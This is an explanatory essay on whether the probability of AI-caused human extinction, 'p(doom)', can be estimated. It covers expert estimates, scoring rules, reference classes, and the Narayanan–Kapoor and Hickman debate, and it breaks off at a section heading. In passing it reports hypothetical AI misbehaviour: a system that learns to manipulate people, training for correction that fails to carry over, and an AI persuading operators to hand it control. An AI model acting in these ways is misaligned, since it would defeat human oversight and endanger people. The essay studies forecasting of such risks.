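# Can the Probability of Human Extinction from AI Be Estimated? The Dispute over p(doom)

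## What the estimates are and what "unresolvable" means

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. Estimates from people who study AI range from below 0.01% to above 99%, and many others hold that nobody can justify, test or settle such a number. People therefore disagree about both how large the risk is and whether a figure for it means anything, and their position on the first question does not determine their position on the second.

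Estimates of the risk span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who puts it at effectively zero. Here, a low estimator is someone who puts the risk this century below about 1%, and a high estimator is someone who puts it at 10% or above.

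### Where the term comes from

The earliest traced use of "p(doom)" came from a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a comment on the forum LessWrong on 25 May 2009, he wondered why p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the end of the world from any cause, had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". His examples were the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler guessed that the reason was that doom sells. In later comments, at least one of them from 2010, he made a similar criticism of the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that groups formed around a danger attract the people with the highest estimates of it and raise money in proportion to how large the public thinks it is, which makes them bad sources on "the actual value of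 p(DOOM)". One commenter accepted that this bias existed but doubted that anyone could find the value, writing that humanity is so ignorant and irrational that there is "simply no way to get a good, stable probability estimate" for questions of this size.

It is unclear how the phrase spread over the next decade. It appears again on 6 November 2021, in a long written conversation between Rohin Shah, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. The transcript is Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. In it, Yudkowsky imagines a scaled-up relative of MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play games. Its makers train it on video games, text, images and robot tasks until it begins to manipulate people, much as it had learned to plan around the enemies in Super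 Mario Brothers. Shah could see how this would lead to catastrophe if the programmers ignored such an early warning sign. He wrote that whether they would ignore it was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)". A crux is a question whose answer would change the mind of one or both sides. Shah did not explain p(doom) or give a figure for it there.

The term p(doom) reached the general public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, began to warn openly about where the technology might lead. By December the *New York Times* was describing p(doom) as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. In September 2026 a CNBC headline included a researcher's estimate that the chance of AI "killing all humans" was above 10%.

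### What the numbers are numbers of

The people cited below gave these estimates themselves, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano in essays and the others in interviews, public remarks and posts.

| Person | Date | Number | Horizon or condition | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | 10–90% | If transformative AI arrives very soon | AI takeover |
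| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 | About 50% | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | July 2023 | About 20% | None stated | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | None stated | AI wipes out humanity |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | None stated | Things go "really, really badly" |
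| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | Within a decade | Human extinction |
| "15", pseudonymous founder of the site 15.ai | September 2026 | Below 1% | By 2100 | Human extinction |

Only the last two rows give a probability of extinction by a specific date, and they contradict each other. If humans are extinct by 2036, they are also extinct by 2100, so anyone who gives the longer period less than 1% must give the decade less than 1% too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Amodei's 25% and LeCun's 0.01%, because Amodei's figure is for things going really, really badly, which could happen with most of humanity still alive.

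Christiano's estimates depend heavily on the event in question. He put the probability of an AI takeover at about 20% and that of an irreversibly damaged future at about 50%, so at least 30 percentage points of the larger figure come from futures in which no AI takes over. Karnofsky's range, unlike these estimates, covers the odds he thought a reasonable person could hold, and he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confidently above or below it.

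Hinton has put the probability above 50% on his own reasoning, but at 10–20% once he takes other people's opinions into account. Estimates also change over time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his above 80% in December 2023, up from near 20% two years earlier.

Much of the variation in the table comes from the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe. Extinction is the death of every human. Existential catastrophe is broader. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies "existential" to any threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment by advanced AI, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. It reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, such as the Black Death. Under these definitions, an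 AI-designed plague that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. An AI that killed nearly everyone but kept a few thousand people alive for study would not have caused extinction, so someone who expected this outcome could still give extinction a probability near zero.

The LessWrong post *taboo p doom* objects that people discuss a single starting probability for "doom," although extinction and disempowerment should have quite different starting probabilities and may need different measures to prevent them. A commenter blamed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose concept of existential catastrophe includes both human extinction and losing control of most of the universe's resources.

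Some estimates also depend on conditions that are easy to miss. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, an account of an interview with Shah while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, reports that he gives a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention". This estimate assumes that nobody makes an extra effort, and a system can be unsafe in many ways without killing everyone, so it does not imply a p(doom) of 10%.

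### Credence, calibration and scores

A probability can be a frequency, as when physicists observe many atoms of a radioactive element and count how many decay in an hour. Nobody can count doomed civilisations this way, so p(doom) has to be a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, a person who says 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency is applied to a new case.

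A person's credences can still be checked against what happens if they state enough of them. Forecasters are well calibrated when events they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five, events they give a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, and so on. Calibration is a property of a whole record, so a single forecast of 20% can't be well or badly calibrated. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives the local average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but of little help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

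To build a track record, forecasters need questions that resolve, meaning that their answers become known. A good question describes the event precisely enough that strangers would agree on whether it had happened, and it has a deadline and a judge or source to decide the answer. If a question is conditional on some other event and that event never happens, the organisers cancel the question and nobody earns a score.

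Once a question resolves, a formula turns the forecast into a score. The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. The same 70% forecast gives ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it stays dry. If a forecaster gives an event 0% and it happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while the logarithmic score is minus infinity.

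Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

and its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q). That is negative while p is below q and positive once p is above it, so the expected penalty is smallest at p = q. Shading the number up or down, for drama or for respectability, costs the forecaster something on average.

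### Three meanings of "unresolvable"

People who call p(doom) unresolvable can mean at least three things by it, and an answer to one is no answer to the others.

In one sense, a forecast of human extinction is unresolvable because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 10%, another gives it 0.1%, and people are still alive on 1 January 2101. The first forecaster gave survival a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on its rival, is 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who had thought both forecasters equally likely to be right should now favour the second by about 53 to 47. Survival would not show that the 10% estimate was wrong, since the first forecaster also thought survival was likely. It would be much stronger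 evidence against a forecaster who had said 90%, because the likelihood ratio would then be about 10.

Scoring rules that encourage honest forecasts of rain don't do the same for extinction, because extinction forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. If extinction happens, a forecaster who said 10% deserves a better score than one who gave a lower number, but nobody will be left to score them. If humanity survives, the lower forecast always scores better. The first term of the expected score above therefore drops out, leaving (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0, so forecasters get the best score by answering "zero" whatever they believe.

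*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), a *Nature* paper about physical disasters such as the planet's collapse into a microscopic black hole, gives a reason to treat humanity's survival so far as even weaker evidence. It argues that the Earth's long survival does not show that such disasters are rare, because observers can only live in places that have escaped destruction. The paper also derives a limit free of this bias, at most one such catastrophe per billion years, but the limit covers only external causes and so excludes anything people build. Tyler met the same objection in 2009. When he pointed out that the world had gone thousands of years without ending, another commenter replied that finding ourselves in a world that has not ended "is not evidence". Tyler answered that the length of time was evidence.

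A lasting loss of control to AI would leave people alive to observe it, so the lack of witnesses is mainly a problem for estimates of extinction. But the survivors could never confirm that the loss was permanent.

People also call the question unresolvable because the available evidence does not bring the parties to agreement. Shah and Yudkowsky, for example, agreed on much. Both held that plans with very large effects need goal-directed reasoning, and that such reasoning is dangerous when it serves the wrong goal. But they disagreed about a scheme in which people train an AI by judging its behaviour in situations where it is too weak to do harm, and hope that the good behaviour carries over to situations where it is strong. Yudkowsky was confident that this would fail, because he expected the AI's skill at reaching goals to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah was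 unsure whether the scheme would be safe, and saw no strong reason to expect either result. Neither could point to a system of the kind they were arguing about. Shah concluded that the crux was how difficult alignment is. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubted this because he was not convinced that Shah had understood which problems worried Yudkowsky.

Field found something similar on a larger scale: 111 AI experts fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A single survey cannot show whether new evidence would change the views of either group. This sort of disagreement may end if someone builds systems closer to the ones in dispute and people can observe what they do.

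Finally, the event may be too loosely defined to have a single probability. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several meanings of the term: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds human-level AI, or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. These could have very different probabilities, and people would disagree about each for different reasons. Some listeners also take "doom" to mean that disaster is already inevitable, which is a stronger claim than that it will happen.

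Two people can give the same p(doom) for very different reasons. Bengio, who put his at 20%, told Australia's ABC News that his inputs included a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so other considerations must have lowered his estimate. Someone who was certain that AI would reach human level, but saw a 20% chance that it would then be turned against humanity, would also say 20%.

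Careful wording can make a forecast precise. "Every human is dead by 31 December 2100, and AI was the cause" is a well-defined event, but nobody would be left to score it. "Things go really, really badly" is too vague to score, even if many people survive.

Each of these complaints comes both from people who think the risk is high and from people who think it is low. Yudkowsky puts the probability above 95% but objects to using p(doom), as reported in a LessWrong discussion titled *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. Liron Shapira, who finds answers like 0.1% crazy, regularly asks guests on his interview programme *Doom Debates* for their estimates. People who think the risk is low are also divided. LeCun and the founder of 15.ai state figures without apparent discomfort, while others decline to give one because, they say, there are no past cases to base it on.

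## The case that the estimates are too unreliable for governments to use

The most detailed argument against using p(doom) in government also begins with the absence of past cases. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a method that could justify any of the figures quoted to policymakers. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, and he and Sayash Kapoor are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", by which they mean one about as consequential as the industrial revolution. They republished the essay in autumn 2026, when p(doom) was back in the headlines, and wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

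Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments using the estimates. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity or to help companies make private decisions. In a preface added in 2026, they write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that forecasters of AI risk do not intend to mislead anyone. Narayanan himself advises an expert panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organises long-range forecasting studies. The preface is meant to inform policymakers that p(doom), unlike almost every other forecast they receive, does not come from a validated method.

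In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they defend expected-cost calculations for biological risks. They cite a 2019 report, published before COVID, which warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. They think governments should have acted on it. They object only to extending such calculations to extinction caused by AI and to the very long-run future.

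They judge a probability by whether the person stating it could convince a sceptic of it. They know of three ways to try: counting past cases (induction), reasoning from a theory of how the event comes about (deduction), and asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

### Counting past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, narrowed by age or type of car. Choosing different data might change the estimate by about 20%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider good enough for insurance. Choosing the group is harder in politics. In 2015, Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades studying forecasters, pointed out that one could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced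 change of currency. Each group has its own frequency, and the data do not show which group is right, a difficulty known as the reference-class problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a good reference class as a matter of degree, and they consider the problem far worse for extinction by AI than for the Greek case. Proposed reference classes include the extinctions of other species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. They argue that none of these helps a forecaster judge whether a superintelligent AI will be built or whether people will lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties in forecasting AI risk.

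Sceptics of the estimates disagree about whether AI is unprecedented. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two veterans of disputes over environmental catastrophe, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones far more than people admit. If so, earlier technological scares could serve as a reference class, and they would presumably support a low estimate. But a sceptic who rejects high estimates because AI is unprecedented can't also cite past false alarms as evidence that the risk is low.

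Having many past cases doesn't guarantee a usable estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal estimated the risk of extinction from terrorism using a list of more than 13,000 attacks. Their death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by roughly the same factor. He extended this pattern to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion probability of extinction by terrorist attack over the next 50 years.

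He advises readers not to take that figure very seriously. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude, from attacks that kill a few people to attacks that kill thousands, and he had to extrapolate it over another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed during the years the data cover, and future weapons or defences could change it again.

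His data appear to come from *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012), which uses records of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the share of attacks that kill at least x people is x^−(α−1), with α = 2.4. This gives an 18% chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 over the period. The model fits poorly even for smaller attacks. It implies that 4.0% of attacks kill ten or more people, but the actual share was 7.5%.

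The estimate depends heavily on the exponent, which titotal reports ranged from 1.5 to 3 over the period. A rough calculation, not titotal's own, applies the simple formula to 13,274 attacks and a population of 8 billion. An exponent of 3 gives a chance of about 2 in 10 quadrillion that one of the attacks kills everyone, and an exponent of 1.5 gives about 14%.

Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) to their critics is more hopeful about the general method. They found the sizes of terrorist attacks strikingly regular, and took this as a sign that the frequency of small events may yield accurate probabilities for large ones. A *Discussion* (2013) of their paper had objected to predicting rare events from history alone. But their large event was 9/11, which is in the data, and an attack that killed everyone would be about three million times as deadly.

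As titotal notes, AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to draw a trend line. A line drawn anyway would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would be based on present systems, and people who worry about extinction mostly worry about later ones.

### Calculating from a theory

A good enough theory can support a probability estimate without a record of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor take their example from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. The only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust it is.

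Their real example is asteroids, the one existential risk for which they think the method works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises. They can therefore estimate how often very large asteroids strike, although nobody has seen one hit. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, show how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with enough dust to end agriculture worldwide.

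This resembles titotal's extrapolation from terrorist attacks, except that asteroids obey the same physics at every size, whereas terrorists and the police both change their methods. Even so, the estimate covers only the impact. The risk of extinction also depends on whether people would manage to deflect a large asteroid, which titotal points out nobody can reliably estimate.

A reader who commented on the essay added that asteroid risk has a meaningful baseline, the risk if nobody does anything, but AI risk does not, because without human action there is no AI. Assuming that developers improve capabilities but do no safety work is also difficult, because companies work on making their products controllable in the ordinary course of business. So it is unclear what a p(doom) "without intervention" would leave out.

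Physicists have also settled a question about extinction without any past cases to draw on. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that in 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would carry it away, and found that it could not.

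The nearest equivalents for AI are attempts to predict how much computation a human-level system would need. Several rest on the assumption that it would need about as much as a human brain performs, and on further assumptions about how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. They add that even a perfect answer would show only when such a system might exist, not whether people could control it. This seems right. No one has identified quantities for loss of control that correspond to the two Bethe knew to compare.

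### Trusting the forecaster

That leaves judgement as the basis for the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Some people who give high estimates come close to agreeing. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a recent BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

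The best evidence on how forecasters reach their figures comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-run questions) spent months trying to change each other's minds. At the end, the upper range of the experts' estimates of extinction by AI was still at least a hundred times the lower range of the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the participants gave and found almost no quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI persuaded the operators of critical systems to give it control. In another, an AI cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and killed everyone by accident. In a third, it looked for resources in space and left the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no sign that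 the forecasters had knowledge other people lack.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a stronger conclusion from the disagreement, writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" (quoted in The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). The spread alone can't show that everyone is clueless, because some forecasters may have better evidence than others. Two doctors may disagree widely about a patient because only one of them has seen the scan. The disagreement in the tournament is better evidence for Véliz's claim, since participants had months to share their evidence with each other.

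Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record in geopolitical forecasting gives little reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They imagine a forecaster who has predicted elections very accurately and who announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe this, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings. The strength of the argument depends on how much geopolitics and extinction from AI have in common, so the reference-class problem returns as the problem of deciding which past forecasts are relevant.

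### How many forecasts would expose an overestimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if that skill did carry over, a good record couldn't show whether a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should have said one in a million. Extinction is a tail risk, meaning a rare and very severe event, and they claim that no scoring rule adequately penalizes forecasters for overestimating such risks.

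Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each forecast a set of events, and the true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose true probability is 0.2%. F is therefore the better forecaster. They then calculate how many forecasts F needs to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

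G's floor is ε, here 0.01. F and G differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below ε, and F's expected advantage, averaged over all events, is only of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Individual scores vary much more than this through luck. Narayanan and Kapoor put their variance at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). To detect F's advantage, that standard deviation must be much smaller than the advantage, so N must be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that someone who systematically overestimates tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

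Their orders of magnitude are right for the case they describe, and if anything too low, since keeping the constants gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion. But in that case F and G forecast different events, and most of the luck that hides F's advantage comes from that difference. F may get a run of coin-flip events that turn out well, while G gets a run that turns out badly. In a tournament both would forecast the same events, and they would give the same answer and get the same score on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, so this luck would cancel out.

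The essay does not work out this case, but the sum is short. Take an event with a true probability p below ε. If it doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p). Averaged over both outcomes and over all the questions, F's advantage per question has a mean m of about ε²/4 and a variance v that is also about ε²/4. If the total follows a normal distribution, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once Nm = 1.645√(Nv), which gives

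N = 1.645² × v/m² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000.

For the Brier score, m is about ε³/3 and v about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 8.1/ε² ≈ 81,000.

| Which questions F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Different ones, with the constants kept | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| The same ones | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |

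Of those roughly 100,000 shared questions, only about 1,000 have true probabilities below 1%. F and G tie on all the others, so an organiser who could identify those 1,000 would need only them. The normal approximation is rough here, because only about five of the 1,000 events would happen and the result depends heavily on them, but 1,000 questions is still far fewer than 100 million.

Fewer forecasts are needed if the true risks are negligible. In the thought experiment, most of the events on which F and G differ have true probabilities between 0.1% and 1%, so G is usually wrong by a factor of less than ten. The dispute over extinction is often between something like 1% and one in a million. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% was right every time, the chance of that was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If one in a million was right, it was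 almost certain. The result therefore favours the lower forecast by about 20 to 1. A single occurrence would favour the higher forecast by a factor of 10,000, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that scores penalise underestimates of tail risks very heavily.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) lends their general worry some support. It covers results showing that proper scoring rules cannot reliably distinguish between forecasts of a quantity, such as the height of a flood, that treat the extremes differently. A forecast that gets the extremes wrong can have an expected score almost as good as the correct forecast's. But these results concern quantities, and they don't imply that a run of overestimates on yes-or-no questions would be undetectable.

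The mathematics is a smaller obstacle than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. It is harder to find 300 or 1,000 events comparable to extinction by AI. The events would have to be independent, which accidents involving the same few AI models would not be. Forecasters who overestimate how likely these events are would also have to be likely to overestimate the risk of extinction. But someone might overestimate the risk of every plane crash and bank failure they are asked about and still be right about AI.

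Harford describes a project Tetlock is working on, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which looks for comparable questions within AI itself. AI forecasters give probabilities for disasters caused by AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger ones from them. That depends on whether an AI takeover would come about in the same way as an expensive accident caused by AI, which low and high estimators already disagree about.

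### Are the numbers too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upward. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes them readier to believe it could end the world. Within the AI safety community, they write, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction, so the people who take up forecasting may already be more worried than average. A few elections would expose a forecaster's bias toward incumbents, but there is no comparable check on forecasts of AI risk. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

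Tyler made a similar complaint about the Singularity Institute in 2009 and 2010. The complaint is plausible, but neither he nor Narayanan and Kapoor measured the effect, and selection can also lower estimates. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to build it, which would leave less worried people in the laboratories. The superforecasters in the tournament also gave much lower estimates than the AI experts, so any worries that drew them to forecasting did not lead them to high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

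Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring gives forecasters an incentive to report high figures. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for forecasting 0% is unlimited if the event happens, so someone with only a vague range in mind should report a figure near the top of it. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100, the median is 0.01% but the mean is about 0.34%, and reporting the mean gives the best expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively mean by a forecaster's true belief.

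The mean is the right estimate, though, and doesn't exaggerate the risk. Across three million hypothetical worlds, a million at each level of risk, the disaster would happen in about 1 + 100 + 10,000 of them, or 0.34%. A forecaster who can't tell which level applies to our world should therefore put the probability at 0.34%. In any case, extinction forecasts can be scored only if people survive, which gives forecasters an incentive to guess low rather than high.

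### What governments owe the public

The political part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a government acting on a probability must explain its reasons to the people its policy burdens. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby owes nobody a reason, they write, because people can take the odds or leave them. They regard it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would fall mainly on the companies and individuals who benefit from open models. A forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk gives these people no reason to accept the ban, even if the estimate happens to be correct.

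Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the figures communicate well. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only if the number were about a thousand times smaller. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They prefer the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, which they call admirably blunt, although they strongly disagree with it. They think the numbers become dangerous when somebody multiplies them by billions of lives, because even 1% then seems to justify almost any measure. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

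This is a good argument against citing p(doom) as the reason for a law, but a weaker one against the law itself, because a government can give the public the arguments for worrying and leave out the number. Those arguments would have to persuade reasonable people, and some of them might. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, saying that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider "likely to increase x-risk", and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But whether restrictions raise the risk of extinction is also a question about that risk, and it has no better reference class than other questions about it.

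### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman answered the essay a few weeks later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, at the Forecasting Research Institute. She argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that calling a risk "negligible" is one of those claims. Different readers take such words to mean very different things. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions would increase the risk, she asks by how much.

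Hickman answers that estimates should differ because people have different information and experiences and interpret them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor had also objected that repeating the tournament might produce different figures. Hickman thinks forecasts are meant to change in this way. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% by 15 December and 45% on 28 January. It jumped to 70% overnight on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

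She also gives an example of how people can use numbers to find out what they disagree about. One person puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

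The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, which is ten times the figure this person started with. Hickman describes the change as a tenfold increase, which would have raised the estimate only to one in 100,000 and been consistent. The second person's numbers are consistent as long as the estimate falls to about 9.2% if no attack comes. The error helps Hickman's case in a way, because it could be found without waiting to see whether humans go extinct, and nobody could have found it if both people had said "very unlikely" and "quite worrying" instead of giving numbers.

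Her reply partly answers the complaint about the spread, since people can disagree widely even when they all have some evidence. But if they disagreed only because they had different information, months of argument in the tournament should have brought their estimates closer together. Hickman herself cites a follow-up study that traced much of the disagreement to basic differences in worldview, which people can't share with each other as they can data.

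Her point about change over time answers only half of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the numbers might differ if the tournament took place today, but also if the organisers framed the questions differently. A forecast should change with events, not with the wording of the question. Russia's invasion on 24 February showed that the rise in the Ukraine forecast had been justified. A rise in p(doom) from 5% to 15% may reflect new evidence or a frightening month of news, and there will be no similar date on which everyone can see which it was.

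Hickman replies to the objection about the lack of a reference class that nuclear escalation has hardly any past cases either, and that analysts gain something by estimating it anyway. This shows that the exercise can help the people who do it, but it doesn't give a reason that a sceptic would have to accept, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. Hickman also doesn't address their argument about legitimacy or their tail-risk calculation.

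The two sides are closer on how governments should use forecasts than their titles suggest. Hickman writes that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less to a policymaker than the precursors of catastrophe and the scenarios to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor would have forecasters predict AI's capabilities and economic effects, provided the questions measure something that matters. They complain that a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040 depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Both sides would have governments watch for events well short of extinction. Hickman would then use those events to revise her probability of extinction, while Narayanan and Kapoor would leave that probability out of policy.

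## The case that evidence cannot settle which number is right

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no method has yet produced a p(doom) that a sceptic would have to accept. A stronger claim is that nobody could produce one, even with unlimited time and perfect logic, because two ideal reasoners could study the same evidence and still arrive at 1% and 50%.

### Knight's distinction

People in the 2026 debate often borrow their terms from the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Knight thought a risk could be measured by calculation or from records of past cases. FEE, an American free-market foundation, illustrates the first method with dice and the second with warehouse fires. A firm can insure against a measurable risk and count the premium as a cost. Knight thought profit came from the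 remaining uncertainty, which nobody can insure.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that neither method works for extinction by AI. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, made a similar point about catastrophes in general in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He said economists have good tools for risks they can price but are less comfortable with enormous disasters whose probabilities are uncertain. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for a Georgetown University think tank, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Rolling a die involves randomness, and it also involves ignorance if the roller doesn't know what is on the die's faces. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

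Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman, whom Mises Wire quotes, thought it invalid because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. People seem to compare estimates even when they think everyone is ignorant. Véliz, for example, attributes the spread of predictions to cluelessness, but also wrote that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a more worried group, as The Irish Times reports.

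Knight's distinction doesn't show that evidence can never settle p(doom). Warehouse fires were presumably uncertain in his sense until somebody kept records of them, so a probability that nobody can measure today may be measurable later. Anyone who claims that evidence can't settle the question has to explain why later evidence won't help either.

### Canonical and non-canonical probabilities

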